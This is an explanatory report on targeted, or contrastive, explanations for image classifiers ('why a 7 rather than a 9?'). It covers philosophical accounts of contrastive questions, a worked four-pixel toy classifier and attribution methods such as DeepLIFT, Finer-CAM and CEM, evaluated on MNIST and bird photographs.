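# Targeted explanations: showing why an image classifier did not choose a given class

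## What a targeted explanation asks

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which make too many small calculations for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a single decision by marking parts of the image, usually the parts that led the classifier to its answer. In a targeted explanation, the user names a class that the classifier did not choose, and the method marks the parts of the image that explain why. For example, it can show why the classifier labelled a digit as a 7 rather than a 9, or rather than a 2.

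The digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals that has served as a standard test for classifiers since 1994. US Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote them. According to Yadav and Bottou (2019) in *Cold Case*, the makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, smoothed its edges with grey levels, and placed its centre of gravity in the middle of a 28 by 28 pixel image. MNIST has ten classes, 0 to 9, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The task is easy, and a variant of LeNet-5, a small network design from the 1990s, misclassified only 0.82% of the test images when Yadav and Bottou trained it. "Why not a 9?" is therefore mostly a question about images the classifier got right.

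For each image, the network computes ten class scores, or logits, one per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted class, y. A further step turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The target class, t, is the class the user asks about, and the margin is the score of y minus the score of t. A positive margin means that y scores higher than t.

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one of these outputs, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. Such maps are mostly used to answer the standard question, "why y?", without considering an alternative. That works well enough unless someone has an alternative in mind. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bird that a classifier labels a Crested Auklet. A standard map might mark its crown, slender neck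 and coloured beak. Cormorants share many of those features, so the map does little to explain why the classifier did not choose Red Faced Cormorant. Similarly, the top bar and long stroke of a 7 are good reasons to call it a 7, but plenty of 9s have both.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers studied this form of question for decades before anyone applied it to image classifiers. In *The Scientific Image*, Van Fraassen (1980) uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Stressing "apple" contrasts the apple with the other fruit in the garden, while stressing "eat" contrasts eating the apple with handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the second question but a poor one to the first. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question includes a set of alternatives, usually unspoken, that he calls the contrast class. He credits the point to an unpublished manuscript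 that Bengt Hannson circulated in 1974. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from Alan Garfinkel in which a journalist asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, which is probably not what the journalist wanted to know.

Hannson suggested that an answer favours the actual outcome over its alternatives if it makes that outcome more likely than the average of the alternatives. Van Fraassen points out that irrelevant answers can pass this test. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so "he took vitamin C" passes even if the vitamin does nothing.

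Explaining an outcome and noting that it rules out an alternative is not enough to explain why the outcome occurred rather than that alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives an example in *Making a Difference*. Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams both run well but Christie does not. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. If it were enough to explain the win and rule out the other runners, the same explanation would have to work for every rival. People make this mistake when they treat a standard attribution map as an answer to "why not a 9?" They reason that the highlighted strokes make the image a 7, so it isn't a 9, but they would get the same map whichever of the nine other digits they asked about.

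David Lewis proposed a stricter rule: cite a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the alternative. In his example, he went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton replies with a variation in which Oxford also invites him. The Monash invitation still satisfies Lewis's rule, but it no longer explains the choice. Lipton's own account, the Difference Condition, therefore requires both a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event for the alternative. In the original example, these are the invitation from Monash and the lack of one from Oxford. For digits, the absence is often the larger part of the explanation, since a 7 would need an additional stroke to be a 9.

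Lipton admits that his account works well only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as a patient who caught a disease and another who did not. It is harder to apply when a single process could have gone two ways, as when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls. A classifier with one image as its input is a case of this second kind. Miller distinguishes between the question "Why is this image a 7 rather than a 9?", which compares an actual output with a hypothetical one, and "Why is this image a 7, while that one is a 9?", which compares two actual outputs. Targeted explanations answer the first question, although some methods use a real 9 to help.

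Contrastive questions attracted wide interest in AI after Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He uses Lipton's terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for what the questioner expected instead. His running example is a system that classifies pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal pictured has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes or wings. Miller also warns against giving a complete explanation of each class, because the user then has to work out the difference alone.

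Some philosophers disagree. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering that question would require a full account of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Miller also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden foil, because people sometimes want a full account of how something came about. That seems to me true of much ordinary curiosity, so the standard explanation still has its own use.

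In a targeted explanation, the user chooses the foil, which is the non-predicted class to compare with the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the choice of this class "non-trivial". According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing techniques commonly use the closest alternative that would change the model's decision, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

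*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) uses the word "targeted" and gives a toy example, a photograph of a spoonbill, which is a pink wading bird with a flat beak. A child asks "Why Spoonbill?", and the explanation highlights the body and head. An ornithologist, who knows that flamingos have the same colour and body shape, asks "Why Spoonbill, rather than a Flamingo?" Now the explanation highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape. If the question is about a fox instead, the explanation highlights nearly the whole bird. The lecture slides *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) add that spoonbills and flamingos also differ in their legs, but the flamingo explanation leaves the legs unmarked, so the ornithologist finds out that the network has not learned this difference.

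The slides define targeted explanations as those that "highlight contextually relevant regions in an image". This definition covers answers to three questions: "Why P?", "What if?" and "Why P, rather than Q?" From here on, this report uses the term only for answers to the third, where Q is a named class that the classifier did not predict. "Contrastive explanation" is the general term for any answer to "why this rather than that?"

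### Four questions behind "why not a 9?"

Naming t fixes the contrast class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that even traditional views can accept this, since it only specifies more exactly what needs explaining. But van Fraassen's theory also includes a relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he left this relation unconstrained, so a strange enough choice would let the position of the planets "explain" the hour of somebody's death.

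Classifiers have a milder form of the same trouble. Fix the image, y and t, and there are still at least four things that people offer as the reason why the answer was not t:

- **What evidence for t is in the image?** This is an ordinary attribution map for the score of t instead of the score of y. For a 7 with target 9, it might mark the top bar. Strictly, it shows what the 9 had going for it, which is nearly the opposite of why it lost.
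- **What makes y beat t?** Here the margin matters, and neither score matters alone. A stroke that adds the same amount to both scores drops out, however large the amount.
- **What change would produce t?** The answer is a counterfactual, meaning a changed input that the classifier does assign to another class, in this case t. Some methods look only for things to add. The name for an absent feature whose presence would change the predicted class is a pertinent negative.
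- **How much can change with y still ahead of t?** The answer is a semifactual, an "even if" statement: even if these pixels took any value in this range, the 7 would stay ahead of the 9.

A well-known problem with asking what change would produce t is that an optimiser free to adjust every pixel can often find a small change that flips the class to t but looks like faint noise to a person. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, tells the user almost nothing about 7s and 9s. Goyal and colleagues judged that optimising the pixels directly was unlikely to give interpretable results, and restricted their changes to pieces of a real image of the other class.

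The question about how much can change requires a different kind of evidence. One example is enough to show that some change produces a 9, but showing that no change of a given size does so requires accounting for every image in the range. A search that finds no such change is not enough, because it does not rule out the images it didn't check. The proof requires verified bounds, which are limits on the network's outputs that provably hold for all inputs within a stated distance of the original.

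A change that produces t is also easy to confuse with one that only removes y. The two are the same when there are only two classes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are hard to tell apart in that case but are distinct when there are more classes. With ten digits, a method that looks for the smallest change that removes "7" may arrive at 9 every time, so a user who asked about 2 gets an answer about 9.

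### A four-pixel example

A very small classifier shows how far apart the answers can be. It is an illustration made for this text, with no training and no data behind it. The image has four pixels, each with a value from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink):

- a, the gap at the upper left, where a 9 closes its loop
- b, the top bar
- c, the gap at the lower right, where a 2 has its foot
- d, the diagonal stroke

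There are three classes, and each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

- s7 = −a + 2b − c + d
- s9 = 2a + 2b − c + d − 1
- s2 = −a + 2b + 3c + d − 2

The input is (0, 1, 0, 1), a top bar and a diagonal with both gaps empty. The scores are s7 = 3, s9 = 2 and s2 = 1, so the predicted class is 7.

The standard question is "why a 7?" A simple attribution map for a score like this multiplies each pixel's weight by its value. For s7, that gives 2 for the top bar, 1 for the diagonal, and 0 for both gaps. These values add up to the score of 3, and the map is a sensible answer to the question.

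Applying the same rule to s9 gives the top bar 2, the diagonal 1, and the gaps 0. The map for s2 is also the same. Because all three classes share one map, its class sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when one asks about a different class for the same image, is zero. Subtracting the map for 9 from the map for 7 gives zero everywhere.

The margins tell a different story:

- s7 − s9 = 1 − 3a
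- s7 − s2 = 2 − 4c

In the comparison with 9, everything except the upper-left gap cancels, and a = 1/3 produces a tie. In the comparison with 2, everything except the lower-right gap cancels, and c = 1/2 produces a tie. The regions that explain why the classifier did not choose 9 or 2 are both blank in the image, which is why the standard map assigned them no importance.

| Question | Target 9 | Target 2 |
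|---|---|---|
| What evidence for t is in the image? | Top bar (2) and diagonal (1) | Top bar (2) and diagonal (1) |
| What makes 7 beat t? | The upper-left gap is empty | The lower-right gap is empty |
| What change would produce t? | Raise a above 1/3 | Raise c above 1/2 |
| How much can change with 7 still ahead of t? | b, c and d freely; a up to just under 1/3 | a, b and d freely; c up to just under 1/2 |

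In the last row, where the target is 9, c can go all the way to 1 and class 7 still scores higher than class 9, by 2 to 1. But s2 is then 4, so the classifier predicts class 2. A class can therefore score higher than t without being the predicted class.

The last three questions all lead to the same pixel here because the example is so simple. Suppose the writer had drawn the 7 with a crossbar, and a fifth pixel for the crossbar added 0.5 to s7 and nothing to the other scores. The margin over 9 would rise to 1.5, so the crossbar would be part of the answer to why 7 beats 9. It would not be part of the answer to what change would produce a 9, because erasing it would only bring the margin back to 1. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the rest, so the answers can differ in many more ways.

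The blank result for the gaps also depends on the reference value, the pixel value taken to mean "feature absent". Multiplying weight by pixel value sets this reference to 0. One could use full ink as the reference instead, and multiply each weight by the pixel's value minus 1. For the margin over 9, a has weight −3 and value 0, so the upper-left gap gets −3 × (0 − 1) = +3 and the other pixels get 0. For the margin over 2, the lower-right gap gets +4. Changing only the reference value, with the same classifier and image, turns the map from empty to correct.

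Common tests of attribution maps rely on the same convention. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing metrics focus almost entirely on "why A?" questions and neglect "why A and not B?" It proposes metrics for both. Like much earlier testing, these metrics by default turn the highest-ranked pixels black and measure how the output changes. This is reasonable for photographs, but the background of an MNIST image is already black. Blackening the upper-left gap of a 7 therefore changes nothing, and a map that correctly marked the gap would get no credit.

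### Why digits, and what may not carry over

Lipton thought that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Digits supply many such pairs. One stroke at the upper left turns many 7s into 9s, and a foot at the bottom turns them into something like a 2. The reader also knows all ten digits, unlike bird classes such as auklets and cormorants, and can tell at a glance whether a marked region is where the missing stroke would go. Goyal and colleagues use MNIST partly because the images are simple enough that they can show what the digit would look like after the edit. However, adding a stroke shifts the digit's centre of gravity, which MNIST uses to centre each image, so an edited 7 is not placed quite like the 9s that the network saw in training.

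Photographs lack most of these conveniences. A blank pixel in MNIST means there is no ink, but no pixel value in a photograph means "nothing here", since black may be a shadow or a dog's nose. There is also no empty space in which to mark a missing feature, so an explanation has to show the spoonbill's lack of an S-shaped neck by marking the neck it does have.

Photographs also contain objects other than the one being classified, whereas an MNIST image contains only a digit. AlRegib and Prabhushankar show a picture of a bullmastiff next to a cat and ask why the classifier chose bullmastiff rather than boxer. The explanation highlights both the dog's heavy jowls and the cat. The cat may have lowered the score for boxer, or the method may be at fault, and a viewer can't easily tell which. In a traffic-sign example from Prabhushankar and AlRegib, a straight edge at the bottom left is enough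 to rule out a stop sign, because only one sign in the set has such an edge. Hardly anyone would have named that feature beforehand, so a viewer judging by eye might well have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

The same risk exists with digits, in the opposite direction. A mark in the upper-left gap of a 7 looks right to people because they know how to write a 9. But the network may not rely on that gap, and a method could put its mark there only because it draws plausible strokes.

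## Comparing the maps of two classes

Most attribution methods can explain any of a network's ten scores, not only the highest. The simplest way to ask "why not a 9?" is therefore to run the same method for the 7 score and the 9 score, then compare the two maps.

### One map per class

Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, compares the heat maps of different classes for an image of a 3 that a network labels as a 2. The network is modelled on VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and gets more than 99% of the MNIST test images right. Alber uses iNNvestigate, a software library that runs many attribution methods through one interface, and shows the heat maps in a grid. Each row explains the score of one class, from 2 to 6, and each column comes from a different method.

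In this case y is 2 and t is 3, the correct answer. In the row for 2, the maps show the top and left strokes as strong evidence for a 2, and do not show the break between the centre and the right-hand part of the digit as evidence against it. In the row for 3, the left stroke counts against a 3. Alber suggests that these results may arise because the network gives too little weight to whether lines are continuous, or because the training data contains too few 3s with a stroke like this at the lower left.

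Alber then calls all of these points "presumptions", because they hold only if the heat maps are meaningful, and describes accepting that as a "leap of faith". Several methods agree, for example, that the top stroke favours a 2. Alber takes this as a sign that they pick up similar signals in the network, but cannot say which method is best. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several popular methods reduce to the same calculation in networks that have no constant terms, as Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Similar maps may therefore only reflect similar formulas. Deep Taylor, one of the methods in the grid, is also undefined for a class whose score is negative, and a target class will often have a negative score.

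A single row can also be misleading because its values can change without affecting the classifier's probabilities. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose we add 5 to the weight of the top bar in all three scores of the four-pixel classifier. For the 7, every score rises by 5 and the margins and probabilities stay the same, but the top bar's value rises from 2 to 7 in all three maps. Wang and Wang make this argument for linear models, and *Beyond Softmax* (2025) demonstrates the same effect in the heat maps of convolutional networks. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) responds by replacing single-class maps with maps of one class against a competitor. Subtracting one map from the other removes whatever the two scores have in common, including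 arbitrary additions like the 5.

### Erasing part of an 8 to make a 3

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tried subtracting one class's map from another's on MNIST. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's output for an image with its output for a reference image, and divides the difference among the pixels so that their contributions add up to it exactly. For MNIST the reference is an all-black image, because every digit has a black background.

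DeepLIFT first runs the network on both images and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. It then works backwards from the class score. Where a unit computes a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its difference from the reference. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT replaces the slope used in an ordinary gradient calculation with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. A pixel's multiplier is the product of these weights and ratios along each path from the pixel to the score, summed over all paths. The pixel's contribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

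DeepLIFT uses differences instead of slopes because units can saturate. For example, an output might rise with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stay flat. If both inputs are 1, the slope for each is zero and erasing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. DeepLIFT compares this state with the one where both inputs are 0 and credits each input with half of the rise.

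This basic version, called the Rescale rule, still goes wrong in some cases. If a small network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to one of them. In the same example, a second version, RevealCancel, splits the credit equally. It handles positive and negative influences separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other.

For the experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers that reached 99.2% accuracy on the test set. They then scored each pixel by a simple difference:

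- difference = contribution to the original class − contribution to the target class

They erased pixels in descending order of this difference, skipping any where it was not positive, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They then measured the change in the log-odds between the two classes. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which in a softmax network equals the margin. They used 1,000 test images of the original class. *c-Eval* (2019) lists the four conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1.

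DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds towards the target class more than the Rescale rule and the other methods that work backwards through the network. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the image, did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the pixel value. Using ten steps instead of five made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is probably uncommon on MNIST. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients, which would carry much of the information about what counts against a class. The changes in log-odds appear as box plots, and the text gives only the order of the methods, so it is hard to say how large DeepLIFT's lead was.

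*c-Eval* proposes a different measure of explanation quality and applies it to 4s, 8s and 9s. This measure ranks the methods in the same order as the log-odds, except for DeepLIFT on 4s and 8s. Three of the four conversions start from a 4 or an 8, so DeepLIFT's lead may be partly due to the choice of test.

All four conversions work by erasing ink. An 8 without its left side looks like a 3, and without its upper right it looks like a 6. Erasing can't add strokes, so it can't turn a 3 into an 8 or a 7 into a 9. The experiment therefore covers only pairs in which the original digit roughly contains the target.

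It also compares only two classes. When turning a 9 into a 1, erasing the left side of the loop could easily leave a 7. The log-odds between 9 and 1 might still improve, even though the network would now predict a third class.

### Why blank pixels get zero

Even if the experiment had allowed drawing as well as erasing, the ranking would not have shown where to draw. A DeepLIFT contribution is a multiplier times the pixel's difference from the reference, and for a blank pixel that difference is zero when the reference is black. The same is true of integrated gradients starting from a black image and of gradient times pixel value, which, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. Subtracting the map for t doesn't help, because both maps are zero at blank pixels, which is why the map of 7 against 9 was empty in the four-pixel example.

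The result changes if the programmer scales the pixels differently. Suppose blank is −1 and full ink is 1, instead of 0 and 1. On this scale, the margins of the four-pixel classifier become:

- s7 − s9 = −0.5 − 1.5a
- s7 − s2 = −2c

Both gaps now have the value −1. Weight times pixel value gives the upper-left gap +1.5 in the comparison with 9, and the lower-right gap +2 in the comparison with 2. All other pixels get 0. The gaps now show up, although the classifier gives every image the same scores as before.

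In general, scaling subtracts a number m from each pixel value x and divides the result by another number. The division doesn't affect the map, because the weights grow by the same factor. The map therefore shows the original weight times (x − m), so m is the reference value, even if nobody meant to choose one. In the example above, m is mid-grey.

Many MNIST programs subtract the average pixel value of the training images, which is about 0.13. A blank pixel then counts for 0.13 times its weight and a fully inked pixel for 0.87 times, almost seven times as much. Missing strokes therefore appear only faintly in such a map, and a viewer could easily dismiss them as noise next to the bright strokes of the digit.

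No reference value is clearly right. Alber changes the reference for integrated gradients from black through grey to white on the same photograph, and the map changes considerably, although a plain image of any shade contains no useful information. With digits, a white reference gives zero to fully inked pixels, which is the opposite of the fault with a black one. Mid-grey avoids both faults, but a uniformly grey square is not much like any training image. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference according to what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several.

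The plain gradient needs no reference. For the margin over 9, it assigns −3 to the upper-left gap, meaning that ink there would reduce the lead of 7 over 9. Shrikumar and colleagues still count the lack of a reference as a limitation, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current image. This doesn't matter in the four-pixel classifier, where the slope is the same everywhere, but in a real network a faint smudge in the gap may have quite a different effect from a full stroke.

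### Choosing which classes to subtract

Later methods apply the same idea to photographs, where the classes may number in the hundreds. Wang and Wang start from a slightly different question, "why this class, but not others?", and compare three ways of answering it. Writing map(y) for the attribution map of the predicted class, the three are:

- **Mean contrast:** map(y) minus the average of all the other maps
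- **Max contrast:** map(y) minus the map of the highest-scoring other class
- **Weighted contrast:** map(y) − Σ α(s) × map(s), where the sum runs over every class s except y

The weight α(s) is the exponential of the score of s divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes except y. In other words, it is the probability of s if y were not an option. (Wang and Wang write t for the class they are explaining, which is y here.)

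They prove that the weighted contrast of gradients is proportional to the gradient of the probability of y. When the score of s rises slightly, the probability of y falls in proportion to the probability of s, so the softmax already contains the right weights. One backward pass from the probability therefore replaces a separate pass for each class. This single pass can cause numerical problems when the network is very confident, as it usually is on MNIST, because the softmax is then almost flat.

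In the four-pixel example, the weights are 0.73 for class 9 and 0.27 for class 2. The weighted gradient is about −2.2 at the upper-left gap and −1.1 at the lower-right gap. This reasonably answers "why a 7 and nothing else?", but it mixes the reasons against 9 with the reasons against 2. Wang and Wang note that their method also works with any subset of classes. If t is the only other class in the subset, its weight is 1 and the weighted contrast becomes plain subtraction.

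They criticise the max contrast because the maps for the two highest-scoring classes are exact negatives of each other and carry no information about the third. But a targeted explanation should behave this way, since whatever favours 7 over 9 counts equally against 9 over 7. The mean contrast is much less useful for this purpose. On photographs of 200 bird species, it averages so many maps that the result hardly differs from the original map for y.

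Many of the experiments use GradCAM, which works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. This layer contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. GradCAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together, and stretches the result over the image. Using a late layer partly avoids the zero-pixel problem, because a unit there can be active over an empty part of the image.

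In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gives albatross a probability of 0.22 and northern fulmar 0.73. Blurring the regions that count against albatross should raise its probability. The albatross probability fell below 0.05 when they blurred the regions that GradCAM marked as negative, but rose to 0.84 when they used the weighted version of GradCAM.

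The averages show the same pattern. Wang and Wang took bird photographs on which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and measured its probability relative to the top class alone. It averaged 0.29. It rose to 0.41 when they kept only the regions that ordinary GradCAM marked as positive for this class and blurred the rest, and to 0.42 when they kept only the negative regions, so the sign of the map made practically no difference. With the weighted version, it was 0.78 for the positive regions and 0.14 for the negative ones. The weighted version also did better on aircraft, food, flowers and cars. This is strong evidence that subtraction helps when two classes are close rivals, but it does not cover questions like "why is this clear 7 not a 2?", where the target class has a probability near zero.

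### Subtracting before or after drawing the map

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, make a small change to GradCAM and similar methods. They compute each feature map's weight from a difference of two scores:

- weight = (gradient of the score of y) − γ × (gradient of the score of t)

Here γ sets the strength of the comparison. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary GradCAM, and at γ = 1 it explains the margin. (Zhang and colleagues use "target class" for the class being explained, and call the other one the reference class.)

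Subtracting one finished GradCAM map from another gives a different result, because GradCAM normally sets negative values to zero as its last step. Suppose an empty gap counts −1 towards class 7 and −3 towards class 9. The gap favours 7 over 9 by 2, and Finer-CAM with γ = 1 will show that. But in the finished maps both values are zero, so their difference is zero too. Zhang and colleagues also found that subtracting finished maps of birds gave noisy pictures, while Finer-CAM left the background clean.

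The region Finer-CAM highlights depends on which other class is used for comparison. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow and black bird, ordinary GradCAM highlights the yellow neck and chest, but the three most similar classes also have yellow bodies. Finer-CAM highlights the wing when the other class is Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it is canary, and the back when it is bananaquit.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated how much further the probability of the explained class fell than that of the most similar class. On a set of 525 bird species, this relative drop averaged 0.174 for GradCAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM with its usual settings, which combine comparisons with the three most similar classes. Comparing with only the second most likely class gave 0.198, while comparing with only the fourth gave 0.174, no better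 than GradCAM.

The gains are modest, and the last figure is easy to misread. The measure always uses the most similar class as the rival, so correctly explaining "why not the fourth class?" would add little to a map's score. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that comparing with the second class optimises the measure directly.

Their default for γ is 0.6, which seems a poor choice for a targeted explanation, because only γ = 1 fully removes what the two classes have in common. At 0.6, a feature that adds equally to both scores keeps 40% of its weight, so a 7's top bar could still show up as a reason why it is not a 9. An arbitrary amount added to every class's weights would also keep 40% of its size.

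Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which they revised in 2026, also blame the habit of explaining a single score, but they let the finished maps compete instead of subtracting them. The first version of their paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, describes the procedure. The user picks a set of classes and makes a map for each. At every pixel, a softmax across the maps gives each class a share:

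- share(y) = exp(map(y) / 0.1) / Σ exp(map(k) / 0.1), where the sum runs over all classes k in the set

The method multiplies map(y) by this share, then sets the pixel to zero unless the share exceeds an equal split by more than 0.01. If the set contains only y and t, an equal split is 0.5, and y gets a share of 0.73 where map(y) exceeds map(t) by 0.1.

Walter and colleagues prefer this to subtraction because it can keep features that several classes share, as long as those classes stand out from the rest of the set. That is less of an advantage when the question is about one named class. The final multiplication by map(y) also removes evidence that only counts against t. If a pixel has the value 0 in the map for 7 and −3 in the map for 9, class 7 gets almost the whole share, but multiplying that share by 0 gives 0.

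They tested the method on grids of four unrelated photographs and measured the proportion of each map that fell in the quadrant with the right object. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this proportion rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for GradCAM, from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, and from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. The revised paper reports improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 attribution methods and 7 network designs.

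Finding the zebra in a grid that also contains a bison is much easier than telling a 7 from a 9, which share most of their strokes. Another test in the first version revealed the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked how the network's confidence recovered. On this test, the method raised GradCAM's score only from 0.73 to 0.74 on ResNet-50, and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.51 on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The *Now you see me!* project page has an example closer to a targeted question, in which removing just the marked ear from a photograph of a cougar makes the network much less certain of its answer.

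### Splitting the margin into two effects

A map of the margin shows that a region favours y over t, but not how. The region might raise the score of y, lower the score of t, or do both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, separate these effects. They work with concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activations, ten for each class. Using integrated gradients, they divide the margin among the concepts, and then split each concept's share in two:

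- P = the concept's contribution to the score of y
- Q = minus the concept's contribution to the score of t

The concept's importance for the contrast is P + Q. An effect is shared if the concept moves both scores in the same direction, so P and Q partly or wholly cancel. It is one-sided if the concept affects only one score, and directly contrastive if the concept raises one score and lowers the other.

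If we treat single pixels as concepts and use mid-grey as the reference value, the four-pixel classifier has both shared and directly contrastive effects when we compare 7 with 9. The top bar has P = 1 and Q = −1, a shared effect that cancels completely. The empty upper-left gap has P = 0.5 and Q = 1, a directly contrastive effect, and two thirds of its importance comes from lowering the score of 9. A one-sided effect appears only in the version with a fifth pixel for a crossbar, which adds 0.5 to the score of 7 and nothing to the other scores. In a 7 drawn with the crossbar, that pixel has P = 0.25 and Q = 0.

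Visser and colleagues study how a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, tells beagles from English foxhounds, which it often confuses. Several of the concepts that matter most for beagle also raise the foxhound score. One of them favours foxhound overall, though a standard explanation would list it as evidence for a beagle. In the comparison with Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagle less often, more of the concepts raise the beagle score while leaving the ridgeback score unchanged or slightly lowering it. Visser and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why the foxhound is harder to rule out.

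They checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the network's activations. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over a standard ranking by importance to one class was clearest for concepts that favour the other class. They warn against relying on the exact values, because rebuilding the activations from ten concepts loses information.

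The method has a version of the zero-pixel problem when strokes are missing. Its reference is the absence of every concept, so a concept absent from the image contributes nothing. In these experiments, the concepts also come only from images of the class being explained. Applied in the same way to a 7 with target 9, the method would choose from patterns found in 7s, which probably would not include the closed loop of a 9.

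## Finding the strokes that are missing

A map that scores the ink already in the image can't easily show a missing stroke. Another approach is to search for ink that would change the classifier's answer if added. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this with the contrastive explanations method (CEM).

CEM uses two terms borrowed from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills means it is most likely flu. CEM applies the same distinction between what is present and what is absent to a classifier's input. The **pertinent negative** is the smallest set of missing features that would change the class if added. The **pertinent positive** is a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own for the classifier to give the same class.

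For a 3, the full explanation is that certain pixels have ink and certain others do not.

### The two searches

For the pertinent negative, let x be the image and δ the ink to add, with one value per pixel. CEM looks for the δ that minimises this sum:

- c × f(δ) + β × Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ × E(x + δ)

The first term is the condition on the class scores:

- f(δ) = max(score of y − highest score among the other classes, −κ)

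Both scores are for the altered image, x + δ. The term f is positive while y has the highest score, and it falls as another class's score approaches y's. The constant κ sets the margin by which the other class's score must exceed y's. Once the margin reaches κ, f stays at −κ, so adding more ink does not lower it further. The constant c weights this condition against the other terms.

The next two terms keep the addition small. Penalising the sum of absolute values drives most of the addition's pixels to exactly zero, which favours a few marks over faint changes spread across the image. Penalising the sum of squares discourages a very large change to any one pixel.

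E is the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. After training on digits, it rebuilds digits well and other patterns badly, so the squared difference between x + δ and its reconstruction roughly measures how unlike a digit x + δ is. Dhurandhar and colleagues run CEM both without this term (γ = 0) and with it (γ = 100).

The search also restricts δ to adding ink. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their objective resembles those that produce adversarial perturbations, except that an attack can add and delete at the same time. The restriction makes an attack harder but still allows faint additions that mean nothing to a person, so the autoencoder term is still needed to discourage them.

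For the pertinent positive, δ is the part of the digit that is kept, so it can contain only ink already in the image. The condition on the scores is reversed: y must score higher than every other class when the network's input is δ alone. The penalties now favour keeping as little ink as possible, and the autoencoder evaluates δ by itself.

The optimiser repeatedly moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, shrinks every value towards zero by β, and clips the result to the allowed range. It runs 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c, raising c tenfold whenever the class has not changed. It keeps the smallest addition it finds that meets the condition.

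In the four-pixel classifier, only the two gaps can take ink. Changing the class takes less ink in the upper-left gap, so CEM returns that gap and class 9. Without the autoencoder term, the pertinent positive is empty, because a blank image already scores highest as a 7. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, suggest giving only the pertinent negative in this case. The pertinent positive can also be empty on MNIST, since a network has to assign an all-black image to one of the ten digits.

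### The evidence on digits

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried CEM on a convolutional network with 99.4% test accuracy. In their examples, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 changes the predicted class to 5, adding a line across the top of a 4 changes it to 9, and adding a loop to a 1 changes it to 6. The added strokes are usually thicker and easier to read when CEM includes the autoencoder term.

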